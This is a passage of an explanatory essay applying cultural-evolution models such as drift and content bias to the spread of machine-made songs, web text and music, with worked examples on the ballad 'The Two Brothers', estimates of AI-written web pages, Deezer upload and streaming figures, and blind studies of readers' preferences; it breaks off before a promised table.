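# Cultural evolutionary models of machine-generated content displacing human culture

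## Culture as something that evolves

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, styles, stories and practices change as people adopt some from one another and drop others. Researchers in the field treat a culture as a population of items, some common and some rare, and ask how the common ones became common. They developed their methods by studying human cases such as languages, pottery, folk tales and first names. AI systems now write, draw and compose much of what a person might copy, and they also rank and recommend much of what a person sees. Machine-made content, meaning content that an AI system produces wholly or mainly, displaces human-made content if it spreads enough to reduce the human share of what people make, see or copy. Researchers can use the field's models to help work out when that would happen. Measuring the human share would not be enough to show whether people had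 lost influence over their own culture, as the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment holds they would.

*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) defines culture as information that passes between individuals through social learning rather than genes, and most of the field uses this definition. Culture in this sense includes beliefs, attitudes, knowledge, skills, customs and institutions. Social learning includes learning from things people have made as well as from watching them, so someone who learns a song from a recording has learned it socially even if the singer is dead. The unit of culture is the cultural variant, which is one of several alternatives that a person can acquire from others, such as one of two tunes for the same ballad.

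### Variation, transmission and selection

The British ballad "The Two Brothers" illustrates variation, transmission and selection. Francis James Child collected its words in the nineteenth century, and *The Two Brothers*, a case study of the same name, examines how its melody differs between versions. These differences are variation. New versions arise when a singer misremembers a phrase, improves it on purpose or adds part of another song. Transmission occurs when one person passes a version to another, usually with some loss. Selection occurs when one version becomes more common than another because people adopt it more readily.

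With those three in place, the comparison with biology is close enough to be useful in practice. A team under Patrick Savage analysed 10,062 folk melodies, 4,125 of them British or American and 5,937 Japanese, and concluded that they evolve by descent with modification, according to Keio University's *Music Evolves Like Genes* (2022). In *Contrasting statistical patterns in melodic and molecular evolution reveal distinctive constraints*, McBride and Fitch (2026) adapted the method biologists use to align protein sequences so that it could handle rhythm, then used it to align 40,000 variants of Irish dance tunes.

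Selection in culture works through biases in copying, three of which matter most here. Under content bias, people copy a tune because of something in the tune itself, such as a catchy refrain. Under prestige bias, they copy it because a singer they respect sings it, whatever its merit. Under frequency-dependent bias, they copy it based on how common it is, which can mean joining the majority or avoiding it.

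Darwin remarked that languages change much as species do, but the quantitative study of cultural evolution began only in the 1970s and 1980s. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, in a 1981 book, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in a 1985 book, adapted to culture the mathematics that population geneticists had developed earlier in the century. Acerbi and Mesoudi stress that they borrowed the tools but left out the genetic assumptions that did not fit. A child inherits genes from two parents but may learn a tune from a parent, an unrelated elder, a friend or a broadcast. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modelled each of these routes, including the one-to-many transmission of mass media. Boyd and Richerson added conformity and the copying of prestigious people, neither of which has a clear counterpart in genetics.

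### Copying without any preference

Before asking whether people prefer what machines make, one needs to know what would happen if they had no preference. As an illustration, not a published model of AI, suppose 100 people sing the ballad, 60 to an old tune and 40 to a new one that an AI system composed. Let p be the share of the variants people currently hold that are machine-made, so p = 0.4. In each round, every singer picks one of the previous round's 100 singers at random and adopts that person's tune.

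The expected share in the next round is again 0.4, since each singer has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with the machine-made tune. The actual share will differ slightly. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the current share and N is the number of singers, or about 0.05 here. After one round, p could easily be 0.35 or 0.45. In this process, called drift, each round starts from the share the last one reached, and nothing pulls it back towards 0.4.

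If nobody introduces new tunes, drift eventually leaves only one. Nobody can copy a tune that is no longer sung, so shares of 0 and 1 are permanent, and p eventually reaches one of them. The machine-made tune's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share, 40 per cent, because the expected share never changes and the final share can only be 0 or 1. A standard approximation from population genetics puts the average time this takes at about 135 rounds for 100 singers, and a hundred times as long for 10,000. Among 100 singers, a tune that one person has just made up has a 1 per cent chance of taking over and a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first round.

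Machine-made variants could in principle replace human ones through drift alone, without anyone liking them better. But drift is very slow in a large population. With 10,000 singers, the standard deviation falls to half a percentage point, so a jump of ten points in one round would need another explanation, either a bias or a large influx of new material.

Archaeologists have used random copying as a test in this way. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how Neiman compared the diversity of decorated pottery made in southern Illinois between 200 BC and AD 600 with the diversity that drift alone would produce. A match pointed to drift, and a mismatch pointed to selection. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* discusses a similar model for fads, in which styles rise and fall only because people copy one another at random. For songs, the obvious alternative explanation to drift is memory,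 and *Predicting Variation of Folk Songs* considers the hypothesis that singers preserve the phrases that are easiest to remember.

However, data can fit a model of random copying even when people do not copy at random. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found that deterministic forces almost entirely govern the popularity of baby names: a name spreads and fades like an infection, with a delay and a memory. Yet the resulting mix of common and rare names resembles what pure drift would produce. Random copying is therefore best used as a baseline for comparison rather than as an explanation.

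### Machine culture

*Machine culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), is the most ambitious attempt to bring AI into this framework, and the team includes several of the field's leading modellers. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and claim that machines now alter variation, transmission and selection at once. They cite Europe between 1300 and 1600 as a precedent, when Chinese gunpowder added variation, the printing press changed transmission and a revived taste for classical ideals changed selection.

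Recommender systems act on selection. They largely determine which songs a listener encounters, though they add no new ones. A content-based filter finds songs like those the listener already enjoys. A popularity ranking favours what is common. A collaborative filter finds two listeners with overlapping histories and offers each of them what the other liked. These methods are automated copying biases that serve a company's objective, which is often to maximise engagement for profit. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a finding that the "who to follow" feature on X, formerly Twitter, most helped the accounts that were already most popular.

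Chatbots affect transmission. Someone who might once have learned the ballad from a grandmother can now ask a chatbot for the words and for advice on how to sing it. This may preserve more of well-documented material than human memory does, but less of the culture of languages and communities with little text in the training data. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that using language models to edit writing could erode what is distinctive about such communities.

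Evidence that machines can produce cultural variation comes partly from image generators, which recombine familiar concepts, as in the often-cited armchair shaped like an avocado. The better evidence comes from the board game Go. By one algorithmic measure, the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose suddenly after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Some of the rise came from imitation, but players also began to find moves unlike both older human play and AlphaGo's own, so people were building on the machine's variants. It is uncertain how far this applies to songs, because a melody has no equivalent of a game's result to show whether it is good.

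Assigning one technology to each process is a matter of emphasis, since chatbots also produce new variants and image generators also suggest how to refine an idea. People select among machines too, by rating their answers during training and by choosing which products to use. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of effects tentative, and some of the effects could go either way. Image generators, for example, might draw more people into creative work or crowd them out. They also concede that researchers don't yet know how to measure the influence of algorithms separately from that of ordinary social learning. Their list identifies where to look for effects but gives few estimates of their size.

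### A technology like print or markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are a means for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies are. They object to thinking of the models as intelligent agents, present or future. A market price compresses countless facts about production into one number that a buyer can act on, and a language model similarly compresses an enormous body of text into something a user can query and rearrange. Both lose detail. On this view, a person who asks a bot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

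The two accounts agree on much, including the possibility that models will make culture more uniform, but they disagree about where new variants come from. Brinkmann and colleagues allow that a machine can originate something alien to human culture, as AlphaGo did. Farrell and colleagues hold that people innovate, because they perceive and act on the world, while models reorganise the results. A machine-made tune for "The Two Brothers" may be a new competitor to the human ones on the first account, whereas on the second it is a new arrangement of work by thousands of human composers, who would be partly responsible for its success.

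The view's claim about limits looks less secure than the rest. Farrell and colleagues argued that scaling up large models would not change their nature, and distinguished these models from systems that learn by acting. But trial-and-error learning of the kind behind AlphaGo is now also used to train generative models, as Brinkmann and colleagues had already observed, so the two kinds of system are no longer cleanly separate. The point about human sources does not depend on that claim. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) emphasize this point in *AI as social technology*, where they describe language models as creating social relations between users and the people who wrote the training text. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) treat the same model as both an instrument for reading a culture and a new participant that rewrites it.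 Evans also co-wrote the 2025 article.

### The objection that ideas are not copied

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his allies have long disputed the assumption made so far, that culture is normally passed on by copying. People don't retell Cinderella word for word. Each teller rebuilds the story from what they remember and expect, and it keeps its shape because minds rebuild it in similar ways, returning to the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother. Sperber calls such points of convergence attractors. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) give the example of a student taking notes who corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake instead of copying it. If transmission generally works like this, selection among stable variants is only a special case of cultural change.

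Songs support the objection to some degree. In *Large-scale iterated singing experiments reveal oral transmission mechanisms underlying music evolution*, Anglada-Tort, Harrison and colleagues (2023) tracked 3,424 melodies as people passed them on by singing. The singers changed the tunes in similar directions. Transmission could amplify the biases that singers share and so make certain musical structures more widespread, according to the University of Oxford's *New research shows how cultural transmission shapes the evolution of music*.

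Joseph Henrich and Boyd replied with a mathematical model. If singers' versions move towards one of two attractors, and learners are even slightly more likely to copy people near the first, the whole population ends up at the first, however strong the pull of the second. An ordinary selection model then predicts the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi, who recount this reply, note that it assumes the version people favour sits exactly on an attractor and that no singer ever escapes an attractor's pull. Without those assumptions, both attraction and selective copying shape the result. Experiments are needed to establish how much each contributes, but few have compared them. Eriksson and Coultas did so by studying the spread of disgusting stories. Disgusting material did better both when people retold stories from memory and when they only chose which to pass on unaltered. Choice seems to have had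 the larger effect, since the milder material disappeared completely only in the chains where people chose.

Models that count shares can still be useful despite the objection, as the critics' own work helps to show. Claidière and colleagues grant that treating culture as selection has been a "profitable idealization", and the alternative they sketch still tracks how common each type is. In their example, which uses invented numbers, English speakers have borrowed the word "data" and say it in two ways, one Latin-sounding and one English-sounding. The English form starts at one utterance in a thousand. Each utterance prompts five more of its own kind. A Latin-sounding utterance also prompts four English-sounding ones, because hearers rebuild the word to suit their language, while an English-sounding utterance prompts only 0.1 of the Latin kind. The ratio of English to Latin forms settles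 at √(4/0.1), or about 6.3 to 1, which gives the English form a share of 86 per cent. A variant can therefore become dominant with no advantage in being copied, so long as people convert the alternative into it more often than the reverse. A model of shares can represent this if it includes a term for conversion.

Whether culture is copied or rebuilt also depends on the level of detail considered. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that the plot of Cinderella passes on nearly intact while its sentences do not. A singer may copy the story of "The Two Brothers" faithfully but alter half the notes. Digital media involve more copying, since a recording on a streaming service is the same file at every play. Rebuilding begins only when listeners hum it, cover it or write something like it. Counting is therefore fairly reliable for measuring shares of what people see and hear, but less reliable for what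 they go on to make.

The dispute is unresolved. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) replied to Acerbi and Mesoudi that transmission relies chiefly on processes such as argument and selective trust, whose purpose is not faithful copying. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, raises a different difficulty, which is that variants take their meaning from one another. The same rips in jeans once suggested poverty, later punk, and then fashion. Counting ripped jeans would not show these changes, and counting machine-made songs might not show a similar change in what it means to people that a song is machine-made.

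## What counts as displacement: made, seen or copied

Modellers who track shares must decide what they are shares of, and public debate about AI conflates three possibilities. The made share is the machine-made proportion of all existing items or of newly produced ones. The seen share is the machine-made proportion of what gets people's attention, measured in plays, views or minutes. The copied share is the machine-made proportion of what people take up, by keeping, performing, repeating or imitating it. Displacement can happen in any of the three. In the worked models, p always stands for the copied share, as it did for the singers who adopted one another's tunes.

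The made, seen and copied shares can change separately, as an invented example shows. In one year, human composers write 10 new tunes for the ballad "The Two Brothers" and an AI system writes another 10. A town hears 1,000 performances of the ballad, 20 of them to machine-made tunes, and 2 of its 100 singers learn one of those tunes. The made share of new tunes is 50 per cent, and the seen and copied shares are both 2 per cent. If the system writes 90 tunes the next year, humans again write 10, and nobody performs the extra machine-made tunes, the made share rises to 90 per cent and the others don't change. If a café plays machine-made tunes all day, the seen share could reach half even if no more singers learn one. If 40 more singers learn one of the original 10 machine-made tunes because it is catchy, the copied share rises to 42 per cent, although the system has written nothing new.

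A share also doesn't measure how much human work there is. The human share falls whenever machine output grows faster than human output. If the composers write 15 tunes in the second year, up from 10, and the machine writes 85, the human share of new tunes falls from 50 to 15 per cent even though human output grew by half.

Attention to articles can likewise grow in total while shrinking as a share. The experiment in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) gave 10,922 readers of a news site AI answers to their searches and compared them with 26,639 readers who had ordinary search. Time on articles rose by 6.4 per cent and time on search pages by 58.3 per cent, so articles got more of the readers' minutes but a smaller share of them. Some of the search-page time went to sources and conventional results, so the AI answers themselves gained less time than the 58.3 per cent figure suggests.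 The result is good for a journalist who needs readers, but may not be for one who worries about competing with a machine for influence.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of the share of web text that is machine-generated, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. The sample covers 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and includes every language. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on anything shorter.

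A detector is a program that estimates from the wording alone whether an AI system wrote a text. The team tested five and used two that work differently, because it wanted detectors that would not make the same mistakes. Open Pangram learned from texts labelled as human or AI. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, on the theory that machine writing is more predictable. Of 1.77 million human pages, 5,278 were wrongly flagged as AI by both detectors, about as many as would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

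Each detector makes many mistakes on its own, so the team estimated its error rates to correct for them. Almost nobody published AI text before 2022, so the team could treat nearly every flag on an older page as a false alarm. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the older English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. To measure what the detectors miss, the team ran them on collections of text known to be AI-written. Open Pangram caught about 72 per cent of the fully AI-generated English in one large collection but only 36 per cent of the AI text in other languages.

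With both error rates in hand, the basic correction takes one line:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A detector with a 4.5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 72 per cent detection rate can undercount or overcount machine-written pages. If it flags 20 per cent of pages, the true share is (0.20 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 23 per cent. If it flags 6 per cent, the true share is only about 2 per cent, so the raw count is nearly three times too high. He and Govindan (2026) similarly warn in *DeGenTWeb* that if 5 per cent of sites were machine-written, a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged, even if it missed nothing. Visokay and colleagues applied the same logic in a larger statistical model that let false-alarm rates vary by language, text length and type of site, and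 then weighted each group of pages by its size.

An estimated 23.6 per cent of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8 per cent for English-only pages and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 per cent for pages on .com addresses, compared with about 6 per cent for .edu and .gov.

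The stated range around the headline figure, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, is narrower than the real uncertainty. The team assumed that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed put. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption give between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent. But in a pilot on part of the data, the team let the false-alarm rate drift gradually instead, and the final figure landed anywhere from 9 to 22 per cent, with the share falling towards the end. The pilot data could not tell the two models apart. A recent fall seems unlikely to me on other evidence

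*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a steady rise in text written with AI, using a second detector that mistakenly flags almost no old pages. The exact level and how sharply growth has sped up are less certain.

The estimate covers only longer public pages. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind logins or inside apps, and the length rule removes individual posts, comments and reviews, so the estimate leaves out most of social media.

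### Stock and flow

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found a higher share at an earlier date, with roughly 35 per cent of newly published English-language websites AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They took monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, used the earliest stored copy of each page, and ran its longest paragraph through one commercial detector without correcting for error. A straight line through the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues puts English-only pages at about 20 per cent in May 2025.

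Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Dolezal and colleagues measured a flow, the pages that had just appeared. Visokay and colleagues measured a stock, everything a crawler finds on a given date, including pages from long before ChatGPT. If r is the fraction of the stock that is new each year, then

next year's share of the stock = (1 − r) × this year's share + r × the share among new pages

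Suppose that 10 per cent of all pages are machine-written at the start, that a fifth of pages are new each year, and that machines write half of the new ones. The machine-written share of all pages then rises to 18, 24.4 and 29.5 per cent over three years, even though machines still write half of the new pages each year. The share of all pages would take many years to get close to 50 per cent.

Bestvater and colleagues examined 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of them. Among pages in the sample published after ChatGPT's release, the figure was over a third. The second figure is less reliable because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date and, as Pew Research Center acknowledges in the study's methodology, the dated pages are not a random subset.

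Bestvater and colleagues' 10 per cent is also far below the 32.8 per cent that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages a month later, even though both teams used Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for what the detector misses, and they had no comparable rule about length. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without their length rule, the detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English-language pages. That closes much, but not all, of the gap, and it is a good reason to quote each of these percentages with its denominator.

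Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a third flow figure, which is harder to reconcile with the stock estimate. It averages three detectors over 55,400 English-language articles and finds that the share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated reached 48 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release, then levelled off near 50 per cent from early 2025. A level flow should make the stock rise more and more slowly, as in the illustration, but Visokay and colleagues report that it has been rising faster since January 2025. Articles may not be typical of new pages, since shops, clubs and contractors also have websites and may have taken up AI later. Owners may be running old pages through an AI editor, which changes the stock without adding a page. The speed-up may also partly reflect the assumption about detector error.

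All these counts give a page the same weight whether a million people read it or nobody does. AI text is most common on poorly linked sites, so its share of what people see is probably lower than its share of what is made, but there is little direct evidence. He and Govindan classified whole sites and found that 20.9 per cent of those archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose, against 13.6 per cent of the sites in Bing's results for how-to searches. Both figures are lower bounds. Bing may be filtering out such sites, but timing could explain some or all of the difference, because the searches date from 2025, when the archive's share was also lower. Graphite, a marketing agency that works on search rankings, says that AI articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT, but it did not measure traffic. A page that appears in search results may still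 go unread, and none of these studies measured what readers went on to repeat.

### Music on Deezer

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has published figures for music that bear on all three shares. It has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. The company's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), reports that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days.

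The history of that figure shows how a share differs from an amount. The table combines numbers from We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) for early 2025, Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) for September, Deezer (2025) for November, Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* for January 2026, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) for April and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) for June. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

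| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

In about a year and a half, the share of tracks that were not fully AI-generated fell from roughly 90 per cent to about half, while their number barely changed. The September dip may be due to rounding, since Deezer gave both of that month's figures as "over" or "more than". The column for other tracks also includes AI-assisted songs, so not all of them are purely human. There is no sign in these figures that human musicians are uploading less, but we cannot tell from them how much those musicians would have uploaded without AI music.

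Listening looks very different. Wendel puts fully AI-generated tracks at 1 to 3 per cent of streams and adds that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In streaming fraud, someone typically uploads tracks and has software play them to collect royalties. Nobody hears these streams, so they add nothing to the seen share. If the 85 per cent still held, people's own listening to AI tracks would be 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. This is a rough floor, because it combines a maximum from 2025 with a range from 2026. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) likewise found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

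AI tracks make up half of uploads but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. This gap doesn't show that listeners are turning machine music down, because uploads are all new, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of recordings that people already love. A new song by an unknown human has to compete with those recordings too. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* puts the catalogue at 120 million songs and the AI tracks that Deezer identified in 2025 at 13.4 million. Paste calls this roughly 1 per cent, but it is about 11. The proportion has probably grown since, as Deezer had detected over 42 million AI tracks by August 2026, although it has also begun deleting those that nobody plays for six months. AI tracks therefore get fewer plays than their share of the catalogue would predict, but the shortfall is much smaller than when measured against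 their share of uploads.

Deezer also keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why their share of streams is low. That share therefore partly reflects Deezer's policy. A fair test of listeners' preferences would compare AI and human tracks that were uploaded in the same month and had the same chance of being recommended.

Playlists provide the closest measure of the share copied, because saving a song is a choice to keep it, if a modest form of adoption. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. They built those playlists on other services, so Deezer's policy had not shaped them. In the accompanying survey of a different group, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no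 such tracks.

"At least one" measures how many people machine music has reached, which can be large even when the copied share is tiny. The 57 per cent figure is compatible with a copied share below 1 per cent. Suppose every newcomer had 500 saved tracks and each track had the same independent chance q of being AI-generated. The chance of having at least one AI track would be 1 − (1 − q)^500, which equals 57 per cent when q is about 0.17 per cent. With 100 saved tracks, q would have to be about 0.8 per cent. The library sizes are invented, and real AI tracks probably cluster in some people's playlists, which would allow a higher average share.

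### Hard cases

So far, each item has been counted as either human-made or machine-made. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are now a mix of both, and the same is true of letters and songs.

A woman might write to her landlord about a broken boiler and ask a chatbot to improve the letter, which would keep her complaint and her facts but use many of the chatbot's phrases. If she put the letter on a web page, Visokay and colleagues would aim to count it, because their measure includes AI-edited text. But He and Govindan would aim not to count it. They built 328 test sites by having language models rewrite human pages, and treated them as sites their method should not flag. Whether such text is counted also depends on the detector. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with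 a language model, while Binoculars flagged 34 per cent.

It makes more sense to call her letter AI-assisted than machine-made, since she decided what to say. By that standard, the 23.6 per cent figure for the web includes an unknown number of pages that are not machine-made. Other items count as machine-made even when a person put a lot of work into them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) defined a picture for its survey participants as fully AI-generated if the system created all of it, often on human instructions. A picture would still meet that definition if someone spent a week refining prompts and discarding results, although that person may have put in more work than the letter writer did. Detectors address only how much of the finished item a machine produced, which is a separate question from how much a person contributed.

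Suppose a singer learns a machine-composed tune for "The Two Brothers" and records it with a guitar. Deezer's detector looks for traces that generative models leave in the audio, and a recording of a real voice and guitar should have none, so the track would count as human. Yet the melody is a machine-made variant that the singer liked enough to learn, which is a clear case of copying. If many singers did the same, p would rise for melodies while the made share of recordings, as Deezer measures it, stayed flat. An AI voice singing a centuries-old tune produces the opposite error, since the detector would flag the recording although the melody is human. Specifying whether one is counting tunes or recordings avoids both errors, just as the plot of Cinderella and its sentences needed separate treatment. Detectors of this kind can't identify machine-made tunes.

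If a human writes and performs a song and a recommendation algorithm puts it in front of a million listeners, the song counts as human-made among the songs produced, heard and learned, so no displacement has taken place. Yet in principle, every item in a culture could be human-made on all three counts while machines did most of the selecting. Songwriters also respond to that selection. One may cut a slow introduction because listeners skip it and the platform ranks skipped songs lower. The shortened song is optimised content, meaning content selected or tuned to score well on some measure, but it is still human-made.

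## Content bias: when people prefer what machines make

The singers in the drift example chose at random whose tune to adopt. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that the machine-made tune for "The Two Brothers" has a catchier refrain, and that singers who hear both tunes are slightly more likely to adopt it. Unlike drift, this content bias consistently favors the machine-made tune, and a few lines of algebra show how fast that tune spreads.

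Give each singer of the human tune one ticket in a lottery and each singer of the machine-made tune 1 + s tickets, where s is the machine-made tune's proportional advantage. Every learner draws a ticket and adopts that singer's tune. If a share p of the singers currently hold the machine-made tune, its expected share in the next round is its tickets divided by all the tickets:

p′ = p(1 + s) / [p(1 + s) + (1 − p)] = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

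The human tune's share in the next round is (1 − p)/(1 + sp). Dividing the first share by the second removes the common denominator:

p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by 1 + s, whatever the current share. To go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, a variant's odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes about 189 rounds with a steady advantage of 5 per cent, and about 51 with one of 20 per cent. A round might last years for a ballad but days for a joke.

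The early part of such a rise is easy to miss. With s = 0.05, a share of 1 per cent gains only a twentieth of a percentage point in a round, while a share of 50 per cent gains 1.2 points, although the singers' preference is the same. Starting from 1 per cent, the machine-made tune would have only about 4 per cent after 30 rounds. The change in the odds is therefore a better guide to the strength of the preference than the change in the share. In this model, even a small rise from 1 to 2 per cent over ten rounds implies that s is about 0.07, which is enough to take the share past half in another 56 rounds.

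Drift still matters while a tune is rare. Among 100 singers, a new tune with no advantage has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. With an advantage of s = 0.05, the chance rises to about 9 per cent, so even a tune that people like better usually dies out if only one person starts singing it.

### What the calculation assumes

The model holds s constant for as long as 189 rounds, which is a strong assumption about taste. If s were 0.2 for 25 rounds and then fell to zero because singers had tired of the refrain, the share would climb from 1 to 49 per cent and stop there. If singers instead turned against the refrain and s became −0.2, the share would fall back to 1 per cent within another 21 rounds.

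People may also differ in which tune they prefer. Half the town might have s = 0.2 and the other half s = −0.2, with singers copying only within their own half. If the machine-made tune started at 50 per cent in both halves, after 25 rounds it would reach 99 per cent in the first and fall below 1 per cent in the second. Its share across the whole town would still be close to 50 per cent, so neither change would show up in a town-wide survey.

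Real people also don't reconsider everything they hold in every round. In *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection*, Fay, Tamariz and colleagues (2014) tested models of copying against data from a laboratory experiment in which four groups of eight people had to convey 16 concepts to one another by drawing on a shared whiteboard. The players changed partners after every few games. In one group, the first signs for "soap opera" included a television, a shower and a love heart, while another player drew a bar of soap with a musical note. The others kept their own signs until they met the soap and musical note, then switched, and by the fourth set of partners all eight were using a version of it.

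Random copying could account for 28 per cent of the 64 histories of this kind, and 37 per cent showed significant evidence of content bias. In the models that fitted best, people tended to keep using the same signs unless a new one was clearly better. That inertia would slow a takeover. If only a tenth of the singers reconsidered their tune in each round, a 5 per cent preference would take roughly ten times as many rounds to produce one.

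### Where an advantage could come from

A machine may have an advantage over a human composer just by writing more drafts and having a person or program pick the best, even if its average draft is no better. Suppose the appeal of drafts follows a normal distribution. The best of 10 drafts then lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A system that keeps the best of 1,000 tunes would therefore beat a composer who keeps the best of 10, even if the system's average tune were one standard deviation less appealing.

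The returns diminish quickly, however, and going from a thousand drafts to a million adds only another 1.6 standard deviations. The gain is also proportional to how much the drafts vary in appeal. If the system's tunes had the same average appeal as the composer's but only half the spread, the best of its 1,000 would be barely better than the best of the composer's 10. Machine output often varies less than human output in meaning, but it may not vary less in appeal.

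Much also depends on what the selector is trying to maximise. A platform cannot observe whether people will still be singing a tune in ten years, but it can count clicks. Let ρ be the correlation between clicks and lasting value across drafts, and assume that the two are jointly normal. Then

expected lasting value of the chosen draft = ρ × expected click score of the chosen draft

where both are in standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.3, the most clickable of 1,000 drafts is 3.2 standard deviations above average in clicks but only about 1 in lasting value. A composer who could judge lasting value directly would do better with 10 drafts. The system overtakes this composer only when ρ exceeds about 0.47, and if ρ is negative, selecting harder makes the result worse. The formula may flatter the system, because it assumes that the correlation holds among the most extreme drafts, where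 a tune may be clickable for reasons that have nothing to do with its value.

How well a tune spreads depends on what makes people copy it. Content optimised for clicks can have a large s among people who share on impulse, and a much smaller or even negative s among people who decide whether to share it after the twentieth hearing. This is one way s could vary.

### Judging without knowing the author

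Blind comparisons test whether machine-made work has an advantage apart from any effect of knowing who or what made it. In a well-known early study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. Readers did slightly worse than chance at guessing the authorship and tended to prefer the imitations. The study used the first five poems that the system produced for each poet, so the result wasn't due to picking the best of many drafts.

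Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand. Of these readers, 90.4 per cent read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, agrees with this explanation but objects to the choice of poets, few of whom wrote for a mass audience. He suspects that Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better. The preference experiment used only ten of the hundred poems, five by humans and five by ChatGPT, so adding readers could not make up for an unrepresentative selection. A few of ChatGPT's poems in the full collection copied existing work. One consisted of the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another began with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson.

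Davis finds the imitations banal, and he offers a simple rule based on rhyme and stanza form that correctly identifies about 88 per cent of the poems. Readers who do not know the rule may still enjoy the imitations, and Davis himself calls a preference for a cheerful, shallow poem perfectly reasonable. But s depends on whether anyone would learn such a poem by heart or write another like it, which is a separate question from whether they like it.

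Fiction is a harder test. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models did the same. Readers saw pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. They chose the one that was better written and the one that was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public, and they made 10,920 judgements in total.

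In the first condition, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from instructions and a few examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works at a time, for 30 of the authors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate their odds ratio by dividing the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human one wins. The result is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes the preference look larger than it is. An odds ratio of 5.42, for instance, means the AI excerpt won about 70 per cent of the time. In the table, the win rates for fine-tuned AI are their estimates, and those for prompted AI are calculated from the odds ratios.

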